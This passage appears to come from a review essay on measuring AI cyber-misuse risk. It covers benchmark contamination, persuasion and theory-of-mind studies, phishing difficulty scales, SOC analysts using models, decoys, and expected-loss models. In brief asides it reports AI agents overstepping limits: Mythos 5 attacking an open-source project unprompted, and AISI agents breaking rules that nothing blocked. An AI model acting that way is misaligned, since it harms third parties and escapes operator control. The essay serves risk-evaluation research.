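Kassianik and colleagues measured how serious the problem might be for BOTS, whose data has been public since 2017. They asked the models the same questions without any tools, so the models couldn't search the logs. In one version, the models received only the question. In another, if the question depended on earlier ones, they also received the official answers to those, as the full agents had. The last column covers the points that a model missed without tools. It shows how many of them the model earned with tools, assuming that it still earned all the others.

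| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, with earlier answers | Full agent | Remaining points earned with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% | 50% |

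Three of the models earned at least half the points without seeing any log entries, which is hard to explain without some memory of the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 drops from first place to fourth in the last column. With tools, GPT-5.5 earned only half of the points it had missed without them.

The last column is not a corrected ranking, though, because the points left for a model that remembers many answers may belong to the hardest questions. The results without tools also come from single runs, and a low score there may mean that a model declined to guess. A model that can see earlier answers might also infer some later ones rather than recall them. Kassianik and colleagues describe the results as consistent with contamination but not proof of how it happened. They recommend using private test sets or new incidents before treating a BOTS score as a measure of investigative skill.

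### Tests of social reasoning

Mathematics scores are unlikely to predict whether a model could deceive Ines. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to understand people's behaviour through their beliefs and wishes, seem more relevant. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it to a box while she is away, and the model must say where she will look for it. *PersuasiveToM* (2025) criticises most such benchmarks for relying on questions about short stories, which models may answer using shortcuts, and for involving no real interaction.

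No published study seems to have tested whether scores on these benchmarks predict success at social engineering. The closest evidence is about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people and OpenAI's o3 to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all the facts and could choose which to reveal. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half it had to ask or infer this from the conversation.

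In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when it received relevant facts. The model did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When people replaced the program as targets, o3 was more successful than the human persuaders, and the difference was statistically significant when the targets' knowledge and values were visible.

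On its own, the first experiment might have suggested that o3 posed little danger as a manipulator. Moore and colleagues suggest that the model relied on rhetoric instead of working out what the target believed. This fits the long, fast, factual replies that helped models beat trained debaters. The study covers one model from 2025 and choices between policies. An impostor who has to notice a victim's growing suspicion may depend more on working out what the victim is thinking.

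Irregular's design for CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees, but the scores Epoch AI has collected for it don't fill this gap. They give the share of whole scenarios each model completed, including 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and don't show whether an attempt failed on the technical work or on dealing with the employees.

A direct study would measure many models' social reasoning and then their success against the same kinds of people, while controlling for general ability. Its sample size for the correlation would be the number of models, however many people took part. To detect a partial correlation of 0.5 with 80% power, it would need

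((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.549)² + 4 ≈ 30 models,

where 0.549 is the correlation after a standard transformation (Fisher's). Each of the phishing experiments on real people tested a handful of models at most. Simulated victims would make a study of 30 models practical, provided that they ranked deceivers as people do.

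## What research on people in information security adds

Long before anyone tested a language model in security, researchers studied why employees write down passwords, ignore warnings and click on links. Their methods can help evaluators explain results as well as measure them. A phishing experiment that records an employee's click doesn't show why they clicked, or how hard the message was to recognise as phishing. Newer studies in the same field follow defenders as they work with models, which tests of a model alone don't cover.

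### Insecure behaviour and unworkable rules

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) found that employees often broke password rules because the rules were hard to combine with their work, which challenged the view that employees are careless by nature. The study used 139 questionnaire responses, about half from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction company. People who had to change their passwords every month wrote them down, or used a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3. Some teams needed shared access but had only individual passwords, so members told each other their passwords.

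Security departments also told staff very little about threats, so employees had to guess what needed protecting. They regarded personnel files as sensitive, but often took less care with customer databases and financial data. At Calder Optics, staff who guessed the same way could protect the lens designs less carefully than the holiday records.

Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The interviews are better evidence of why people behaved this way than the questionnaire is of how many did. Passwords have changed since 1999, but the general argument doesn't depend on them.

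If Adams and Sasse are right, *a*, the probability that an employee lets the attacker in, depends partly on the employer. When a company's IT staff regularly ask for passwords by phone, employees find it harder to recognise an impostor who does the same. Bad rules can also affect *b*, the probability that the model completes the technical work. If Calder's password policy leads Ines to keep a list of her passwords on her computer, an agent that reaches her machine has an easier task than on a range without such lists.

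### Finding the step at which a person fails

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) gives a checklist for finding out why people fail at security tasks. The analyst starts with the communication that should have led to safe behaviour, such as a warning, a policy or a training course, and then looks for anything that stopped the person from noticing, understanding, remembering or acting on it.

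Suppose Calder puts a banner on every email from outside the company, trains its staff once a year, and tells them to report suspicious messages. The table applies Cranor's components to Ines, with invented details.

| Component | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Communication | The banner is easy to ignore and also appears on genuine invoices. |
| Impediments | A colleague is waiting for a payment, and the attacker has imitated a familiar page. |
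| Delivery | Ines has seen the banner so often that she no longer notices it. |
| Processing | She understands that the sender is external but doesn't know what to do about it. |
| Application | The training covered parcel deliveries, and she doesn't connect it with a supplier's message. |
| Personal variables | She has worked in accounts for years but has never seen an attack. |
| Intentions | Her manager praises prompt payment, and IT never answered her last report. |
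| Capabilities | She has no independent way to check who sent the message. |
| Behaviour | She plans to ask a colleague, then forgets after an interruption. |

Ines found the message slightly odd and later mentioned it to the IT desk, so she knew whom to tell. Her intentions and capabilities are therefore more likely causes than a lack of attention, though only an interview could settle it. A log would record the same click whatever the cause, but the remedies differ, and more training wouldn't help if she had no way to check the sender.

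Several small weaknesses can add up to a large one. Suppose that the probabilities that Ines notices the warning, understands it, remembers what to do, wants to do it and is able to do it are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The warning then works with probability

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.27.

Making the warning perfectly clear would raise this only to 0.30. If her manager stopped rewarding speed and the fourth value rose to 0.9, it would rise to 0.41. Cranor warned that people may skip or repeat steps, so the multiplication is only a rough guide. She also presented the framework as a checklist whose usefulness still needed testing, not as a model that predicts behaviour.

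Cranor recommends asking whether software could do a task before trying to improve how people do it. Calder could, for example, require a second login check, so that a stolen password alone would not be enough to log in. An evaluator who wants to estimate *a* for a real company has to include such protections, since they can matter more than how persuasive the message is.

### How hard was the message to recognise?

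The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale for companies that send test phishing messages to their own staff. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to rate a message on two components. The first is the number of cues, which are visible features that might reveal that the message is phishing. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, from spelling errors to threatening language, and the rater counts every instance. The second component is how well the message fits the recipient's work and current events.

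Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* shows how the two combine:

| Number of cues | Low fit | Medium fit | High fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | moderately difficult | very difficult | very difficult |
| Some | moderately to least difficult | moderately difficult | very difficult |
| Many | least difficult | moderately difficult | moderately difficult |

In an invented example, Ines receives two messages. The first announces a prize and contains 21 cues, which counts as many: nine spelling or grammar errors, three technical faults such as a disguised link, three visual faults, four suspicious features of language and two common tricks. Because it has so many cues and the prize is unrelated to her job, the message is in the "least difficult" category. The second concerns a supplier's payment and arrives in a week when she is processing payments, so its fit is high. It has only three cues: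 an unusual sender address, some implied time pressure and an imitation of a business process. This combination makes it "very difficult". For one of Calder's lens engineers, the same message would have a low fit and be only moderately difficult.

Imitating a business process counts in both components of the scale. As a cue, it makes the message rate as slightly easier to recognise, but it also improves the fit, which makes the message rate as harder to recognise.

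Click rates vary a great deal between messages. NIST slides on the scale list ten rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%. A company that ignores this variation can easily misread its own progress. Suppose Calder sends 1,000 test messages a year, with these invented results:

| Year | Least difficult messages | Very difficult messages | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 clicks from 800 (8%) | 50 clicks from 200 (25%) | 11.4% |
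| Second | 10 clicks from 200 (5%) | 160 clicks from 800 (20%) | 17.0% |

Staff clicked less often on both kinds of message in the second year, but the overall click rate rose by almost half because Calder sent more of the difficult kind. A manager who saw only the last column would conclude that the training had failed.

*Phishing difficulty explained*, by the security training company CybSafe, gives expected click rates that it attributes to NIST: under 10% for the least difficult messages, 11.6% to 18% for moderately difficult ones, and at least 19% for very difficult ones. CybSafe says NIST worked backwards from click rates to the factors behind them. If these ranges come from the same exercises that NIST used to build the scale, they are not an independent test of it. The rating also involves judgement, and Dawkins and Jacobs advise each organisation to adapt the scale to its own staff,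 which makes comparisons between organisations less reliable.

Evaluators who compare models need to use the scale somewhat differently, because a better model may have an advantage partly from making fewer mistakes and fitting its messages to the recipient's work. Comparing only messages of equal difficulty would remove that advantage from the result. Ratings are more useful for explaining how a model got people to click and for checking that a control message wasn't unusually easy to recognise, which may have been a problem in the phishing experiments on real people.

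The scale may also become less informative as models write more of the messages. Errors in spelling and grammar will be rare, so most messages will have few cues. The rating then depends almost entirely on fit, and the table can give only two results.

### Defenders who receive a model's advice

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model helps people who aren't security analysts recognise attacks. In one experiment, 34 participants each classified emails as phishing or legitimate, judging three emails alone and three with help from Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background judged records of network traffic, first alone and then with GPT-4.

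Precision is the share of flagged items that really were attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that were flagged.

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | people alone | 73% | 91% |
| Phishing | model alone | 60% | 100% |
| Phishing | people with the model | 77% | 94% |
| Intrusion | people alone | 73% | 59% |
| Intrusion | model alone | 100% | 50% |
| Intrusion | people with the model | 78% | 75% |

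The results for the models alone seem to rest on very few items. With three phishing and three legitimate emails, 60% precision and 100% recall mean that Llama flagged all three phishing emails and two of the legitimate ones. GPT-4's scores would fit a test with two intrusions, of which it caught one.

Recall on the intrusion task improved most. The published percentages are consistent with participants catching 24 of 41 intrusions without GPT-4's help and 18 of 24 with it, although the design as described should have given equal numbers of intrusions in each condition. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 39 if each decision is treated as independent. Everyone worked without help first and with it second, so practice may explain some of the gain, as in Meta's uplift trial.

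The experiment is more useful for showing how people treated the model's advice. When participants were wrong and the model was right, they corrected their answer in 14 phishing cases and kept the wrong answer in 8. On the intrusion task, they corrected their answer in 14 cases and kept the wrong one in 6. They also abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice in 3 phishing cases and 5 intrusion cases.

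GPT-4 gave incorrect answers in only 13% of cases. If that figure refers to the 48 recorded sessions, it was wrong about six times, so wrong advice may have overturned a correct judgement in five of about six cases. In the phishing experiment, the odds that participants followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the model sounded definite. If they would have followed cautious advice half the time, they would have followed definite advice about 83% of the time. Following definite advice more often helps only if the model is more often right when it sounds sure.

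For a yes-or-no decision, let *p* be the probability that the person is right at first and *q* the probability that the model is right. Let *k* be the probability that a person who is wrong accepts correct advice, and *w* the probability that a person who is right accepts wrong advice. If their errors are independent, the person's final accuracy is

*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*qk*.

If *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.9, *k* = 0.65 and *w* = 0.5, the final accuracy is 84%, which is lower than the model's 90% alone. Only the value of *k* is close to a figure from the experiment. Halving the model's errors, so that *q* is 0.95, raises the final accuracy to 87%. If the model stays the same but people accept correct advice 90% of the time, so that *k* is 0.9, it rises to 91%. A defensive benchmark such as CyberSOCEval measures only *q*, so a company that chose a model by its benchmark score could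 miss the larger improvement.

### Models in working security operations centres

Most participants in those experiments had research degrees, and none was a professional analyst. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 professional analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 in their work over ten months.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert handling, reports that about 31% of security analysts' queries to a language model concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. Of the analysts' conversations with the model, 41% were one-off exchanges. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the research, says in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context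 that helped them make their own decisions.

The average analyst sent about 69 queries in ten months, or 7 a month, although some used the model regularly. Much of what they wanted from a model was help editing reports, which a security benchmark would not normally test. Query logs show which tasks professionals choose to give a model, but not whether the answers were right or whether investigations improved. The analysts may have been cautious partly because they were putting questions to GPT-4, whereas a current agent can search security logs itself.

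In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a SOC introduces new tools. Two doctoral students worked in a multinational company's SOC for six months and built tools with its staff. The study had 18 participants, including managers and members of neighbouring teams.

Their first tool for writing database queries disrupted the analysts' work and got a poor reception. Most of its examples came from a vendor's website, and analysts couldn't easily give it the details of the alert they were investigating, so it filled in generic or invented values. The researchers added a separate window for log data and examples from the analysts' own investigations. Analysts then reported using the tool more often.

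Data restrictions and a hardware shortage also limited the tools. The analysts could not paste alerts into ChatGPT, so the students ran their models within the company's infrastructure, where a shortage of cloud graphics processors limited them to small models. Another tool was supposed to find computers that had stopped reporting to the security system, but the company had not approved automatic access to the necessary data, so analysts had to keep supplying it by hand. They would have had to do this even with a stronger model, whose benchmark score would not have predicted the problem.

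Analysts treated the output as something to check. They wanted to inspect it quickly, to get consistent results from similar inputs, and to save more time than the checking took. Suppose a model saves an analyst ten minutes on an alert but checking the output takes six. The net saving is four minutes, and if one answer in five is wrong and adds another 20 minutes, the average saving falls to zero.

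Hahn and colleagues measured use and perceived usefulness, not accuracy or time under controlled conditions. They had also built the tools and knew the people evaluating the tools, which might have made the feedback kinder. This makes their account of the early failures more convincing, because polite users would have kept quiet about such problems.

| Study | What it measures that a model-only benchmark omits | What remains unmeasured |
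|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues | whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice | behaviour with real workloads and consequences |
| Singh and colleagues | which tasks analysts give to a model and how often they return to it | whether its answers improved investigations |
| Hahn and colleagues | whether analysts adopt a tool and whether company rules let it work | accuracy and time saved |

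An experiment by Kramer and colleagues, described by Hahn and colleagues, comes closer to combining these measures. In it, 18 analysts worked with models to summarise 50 real incidents. Summaries that the models produced alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while working together could reduce the analysts' effort and make the reports more consistent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, also favours evaluating such help in everyday practice.

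### Deceiving the attacker

Attackers can be deceived too. Defenders sometimes put decoys on a network, such as fake computers or passwords, which waste an intruder's time and raise an alert when somebody touches them. The Tularosa study tested the effect on professional red teamers, people whom organisations pay to imitate attackers. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes a two-day exercise in which participants attacked identical copies of a simulated network under one of four conditions:

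| | Not told about deception | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | ordinary network | suspicion without decoys |
| Decoys | hidden decoys | decoys and suspicion |

This design separates the effect of the decoys from the effect of believing in them. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and collected psychological data. Both the decoys and the suggestion of deception affected the participants' progress towards real targets. Those who believed that deception was in use were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration. *Honeyquest* (2024) summarises related work by the study's researchers as showing that decoys can be effective even when attackers know about them or merely suspect them.

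Defenders have tried to use such findings to model attackers. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) gives simulated attackers a scepticism value of 0.6 if they represent Tularosa participants who were told about deception, and 0.4 if they represent those who were not. The more sceptical attackers engage less with the decoys. This result is not new evidence that the effect exists, because the modellers matched the values to the study's conditions.

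Whether decoys would work as well on AI agents depends on why they work on people. Searching a fake server uses up an agent's time and tokens, just as it uses up a person's time. In the earlier example with a fast SOC, an attack lasting 15.4 hours had a 26% chance of finishing before the defenders stopped it. If decoys made the attack last 50% longer, the chance would fall to about 14%, even without the extra alerts.

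*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), which added decoys to a simulator for training software agents, attributes part of the decoys' effect on people to confirmation bias. Because most things on a network are real, attackers tend to assume that a decoy is real and discount signs that it isn't. A language model could have learned the same assumption from human writing. Mythos 5 made the opposite error in the July incident, when it treated a real person as simulated and discounted evidence that the person was real. An agent that has worked in many test networks might suspect decoys more readily than a person would, or it might attack any server that the task seems to require attacking, whether or not the server is real.

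Frustration may not affect models as it does people. A model may write that it is confused, but this doesn't show that confusion slows it down or makes it give up.

Evaluators could repeat the four conditions with agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 a run, so 25 runs per condition would cost about $16,800 in total. That many runs would usually be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 40%, but not a small effect. Because all 100 runs would use the same model, the experiment would be more like testing one red teamer 100 times than testing 100 red teamers.

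### Ecological validity

Human studies have weaknesses that evaluators shouldn't copy without question. Ecological validity depends on the participants, the task, the consequences and what people expect to happen, and a study can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Tularosa participants were professionals, but they didn't risk arrest. The university staff studied by Czybik and colleagues were doing their ordinary work, but they had recently been warned to expect test messages.

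Precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, depends heavily on how often attacks occur. Half the traffic samples in Tariq and colleagues' experiment were intrusions, while nearly all the alerts in a real security operations centre may be harmless. With the model's help, participants caught 18 of 24 intrusions and apparently raised 5 false alarms on 24 normal samples. If analysts performed equally well on 1,000 alerts of which 10 were real attacks, they would catch 7 or 8 attacks but also flag about 206 harmless alerts. Precision would fall from 78% to about 3.5%.

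The analysts would probably behave differently if attacks were rarer. People look for attacks when they see one every other time, but may stop looking carefully when they see one every hundred times. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, and Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that stress, fatigue and interruptions could also change the results.

Another problem is that university studies can end up with highly educated volunteers, because they are easy to recruit. In the phishing experiment, 22 of the 34 participants had doctorates. They might be better than Calder's staff at analysing an email but less familiar with invoices, so simply lowering the scores wouldn't correct for the difference.

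Self-reports can mislead even when people are honest. Half of the participants in the intrusion experiment said that the model had made them significantly more efficient, but the experiment measured only the accuracy of their classifications. In Meta's trial, the volunteers' impressions had little relation to the time they saved.

### Measuring who is susceptible

In *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity*, Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods published between 2017 and 2025 for assessing in advance who is most likely to fall for an attack. They describe the field as fragmented and say that many assessments measure people once and treat the result as fixed.

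They sort the causes of susceptibility into four groups: psychological traits, thinking and knowledge, behaviour, and temporary conditions such as tiredness or time pressure. They put training, age, past incidents and surroundings in a separate class because these influence the causes but are not weaknesses themselves. The distinction between knowledge and behaviour is important for questionnaires, because someone might correctly answer that they should check an unusual request, then fail to do so on a busy afternoon. A questionnaire also can't record tiredness or other temporary conditions that arise after someone completes it.

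A questionnaire with some predictive value can still be poor at picking out individuals. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.3 with employees' actual tendency to fall for phishing, and that both follow a bell curve. The scores would then account for only 9% of the variation in that tendency. If Calder gave extra training to the 30 employees with the worst scores, only about 6 or 7 of them would be among the 30 most at risk, compared with about 3 if it chose employees at random. Most of the people at greatest risk would get no extra training.

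Testers sometimes build simulated victims from questionnaire traits. A simulated employee who is "conscientious" in every reply will behave more consistently than a real one, whose attention varies during the day. Testers could add temporary conditions, but they would need data on real people to know how strongly each one should affect the result.

Papatsaroucha and colleagues also include over-reliance on AI output in their classification, and say that earlier classifications lacked it. Giving people some wrong AI advice and counting how often they follow it would measure over-reliance better than asking whether they trust AI, though asking is easier. Tariq and colleagues ran such a test, but with too few wrong answers to estimate a rate.

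### Treating agents like employees

Some researchers want to apply models of human behaviour to AI agents. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (Kürtz, 2026) combines psychological theories with management research to describe what shapes an employee's behaviour, including motivation, knowledge, workplace culture and the pressures of the moment. It then draws parallels with agents, such as between an employee's role and the system prompt, and between organisational culture and alignment training or collaboration with other agents.

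Kürtz reports no experiment, so these analogies still need testing. For example, employees avoid security measures that get in their way, and Kürtz suggests that an agent might similarly choose an easily read malicious source over a legitimate one behind a login. To test this prediction, researchers could give an agent both sources, vary how difficult the legitimate one is to reach, and record which it uses. If difficulty made no difference, the analogy would not hold in that case.

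The July incident suggests that the comparison might help in only some cases. Like the employees Adams and Sasse studied, some of AISI's agents broke rules that seemed to prevent them from doing their task. Others broke rules when nothing was blocking them, so fixing the task would not have been enough to prevent all the violations.

The remedies can differ as well. A company can test new instructions for an agent on thousands of messages before using them, which it can't do with Ines. But it can ask her why she hesitated, and her answer may be more reliable than a model's explanation of its own behaviour.

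## From test scores to estimates of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm attackers will do with it. The tests described so far measure some of the factors that affect this, such as whether an agent can cross a network or how often people click on its messages. They don't measure how many criminals will use the model or how much their victims will lose.

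### Capability, adoption and harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. A capable model does harm only if attackers adopt it. They are more likely to adopt a model that cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little expertise or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before.

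Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw a warning from a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misreads them. The best-known paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical version of the attack to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

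Phishing seemed to follow the same pattern. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. Another count of phishing attacks fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the messages wasn't limiting the attackers. But counts of attacks don't measure whether each message became more effective.

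To test capability, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks that an intruder might face, phrased so that the purpose wasn't obvious. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of them and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the blunt requests in an existing benchmark, so a high refusal rate on blunt requests is weak evidence that a model would refuse disguised ones. These models are long out of date, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest.

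Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged this kind of help to be a moderate risk. A chat assistant sped up known techniques, but it didn't let complete novices carry out an attack or anyone attack on a much larger scale. They expected the risk to rise if a freely downloadable model without safety training became much more accurate, or if somebody automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

The misuse recorded since then mostly supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda on chat assistants. Most of the banned accounts that Anthropic studied had used Claude for preparation, and the RAND trial found little clear benefit from chatbots. But in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an agent reportedly did most of the work, which is the kind of scaling they had found missing. The "moderate" judgement was reasonable for the chatbots of early 2025, but it would be a mistake to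 apply it to current agents.

They considered the objection that evaluators should test widely, as an early warning, because nobody can predict which capabilities will become threatening. They replied that researchers have limited time and need priorities. The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025 because the field has moved quickly from chatbots to agents.

Figures for total losses don't show how much AI contributed. *What a fool I was* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), for example, gives a record total of $15.9 billion in reported scam losses. The totals also depend on who is counting. The FBI's complaint centre alone recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

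### A simple model of expected loss

The pieces fit together in one formula:

expected yearly loss = *A* × *u* × *n* × *p* × *L*,

where *A* is the number of attackers, *u* the share who adopt the model, *n* the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* the average loss per success.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 attackers adopt a model. Each makes 20 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That gives 180 successes and a loss of $9 million. Without the model, the same 300 people might have made 10 attempts each and succeeded 2% of the time, causing a loss of $3 million. The model therefore accounts for $6 million of the $9 million. If it also led 50 people to become attackers who otherwise never would have, and they attempted and succeeded at the same rates as the 300, the entire $1.5 million loss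 they caused would count as additional harm.

Different kinds of study inform the terms, and some have very little behind them.

| Term | Evidence | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | arrests, investigations by security firms | most of it, since attackers don't publish their numbers |
| Share who adopt | accounts that AI companies have banned | use of other services and of models on attackers' own computers |
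| Attempts each | records of past attacks, costs and running times of agents | how far staff shortages and fear of arrest hold attackers back |
| Chance of success | uplift trials, phishing experiments, cyber ranges | the effect of defenders, whom most ranges leave out |
| Loss per success | surveys of victims, insurance claims | rare disasters |

For the attack on Calder Optics, *p* is the product *a* × *b* × *c* from the first section, so a benchmark score helps estimate only part of one factor. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes the same imbalance in cybersecurity generally, where researchers have often modelled the cost of incidents but most estimates of their likelihood are still qualitative.

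Errors in the five terms multiply. If every estimate is too high by a factor of two, the product is 32 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, but if each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5).

Even today's total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives a baseline for judging how much AI adds. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* summarises the estimate as about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $200 billion of this is individuals' losses, another $200 billion is businesses' losses and response costs, and the rest is additional spending on defence. An extra $1 billion of harm would be 0.2% of the total, far too little to notice in such figures.

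An average can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a thousand certain thefts of $1 million, but a government would probably treat them very differently. Past data are of little help in estimating the risk of such rare events. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on attacks on the US power grid. The report considers a catastrophe on the scale of a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

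The formula also covers only deliberate misuse. Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack an open-source project in July 2026, so *A* was zero and the formula would have predicted no loss.

### When a later step limits the attacker

Multiplying the terms assumes that an improvement at one step carries through to the end, which may not happen if a later step has limited capacity. Suppose a criminal group sends 10,000 messages. With its old messages, 3% of recipients click, and with messages written by a model, 9% do. In both cases, one click in three yields a working account, so the group gets 100 accounts with the old messages and 300 with the new ones. But if its members have time to exploit only 80 accounts, they exploit 80 either way, even though a phishing experiment would correctly measure a tripling of the click rate.

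The group might still benefit in other ways. It could get its 80 accounts with about 2,700 messages instead of 8,000, which would give defenders fewer chances to notice. It could also pick the most valuable 80 of the 300, if it can tell which those are without much effort. Better messages would then raise *L*, the loss per success, without raising the number of successes.

An agent that worked through stolen accounts could remove the limit. Suppose it raised the group's capacity from 80 accounts to 400:

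| | Can exploit 80 | Can exploit 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Old messages (100 accounts) | 80 | 100 |
| New messages (300 accounts) | 80 | 300 |

The new messages alone add no exploited accounts and the agent alone adds 20, but together they add 220. Testing each improvement separately would therefore greatly underestimate their combined effect.

### Why a scammer might want an implausible message

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that for some frauds a less convincing message is more dangerous, although phishing experiments usually assume the reverse. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to correspond with everyone who replies, and that work is wasted on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story about stolen millions puts off nearly everybody except the most gullible, who are the most likely to send money.

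Let *d* be the share of people who reply and eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay. Answering every reply is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

When one person in a hundred pays, a scammer profits only if the gain from that person is more than 99 times the cost of each failed attempt. In a hypothetical example, a scammer sends a plausible email to one group and an implausible one to another group of the same size, and each victim pays $2,000.

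| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 6 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $30 | −$10,000 | $9,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $0.50 | $19,500 | $11,950 |

When each conversation costs $30, the plausible email finds more victims but loses money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that an evaluation rewarding convincing messages would then measure the wrong skill for this fraud.

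Herley has little direct evidence. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers might just copy the familiar story from one another, while a few scammers with more original stories earn most of the money. The economic argument could still be right for some scams even if it doesn't explain why Nigeria comes up so often.

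It also depends on conversations being expensive. If an agent holds them for $0.50 each, as in the last row, the scammer no longer needs to put anyone off, and the plausible email earns more. In this example, it does so whenever a conversation costs less than about $8.90. Herley himself notes that there is little point in restraint when an attack costs nothing. Most staff in the romance-baiting operation described earlier worked on first contact and building trust, so an agent could replace a lot of labour.

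Using agents for the conversations would also weaken a defence that Herley recommends, which is to waste scammers' time with people who seem promising but never pay, because agents have plenty of time. But some of the work may still take a lot of effort. Herley notes that criminals who empty bank accounts have to recruit and manage "mules", people who move the money for them. Even if agents handled its conversations, a group with too few mules would have the same problem as the group that could exploit only 80 accounts.

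### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The most detailed public attempt to fill in the terms comes from SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The co-authors include Swanda, as well as Heiding and Aguirre, who worked on two of the human trials described earlier.

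Each risk model has four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplied the probabilities of completing each one. They first estimated each factor assuming AI gave attackers no significant help. Then they asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws.

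No data connect a benchmark task to the number of people who take up ransomware, so Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates. Nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part. For every combination of factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates. One attack model, ransomware against small companies, required 50 such estimates from each expert.

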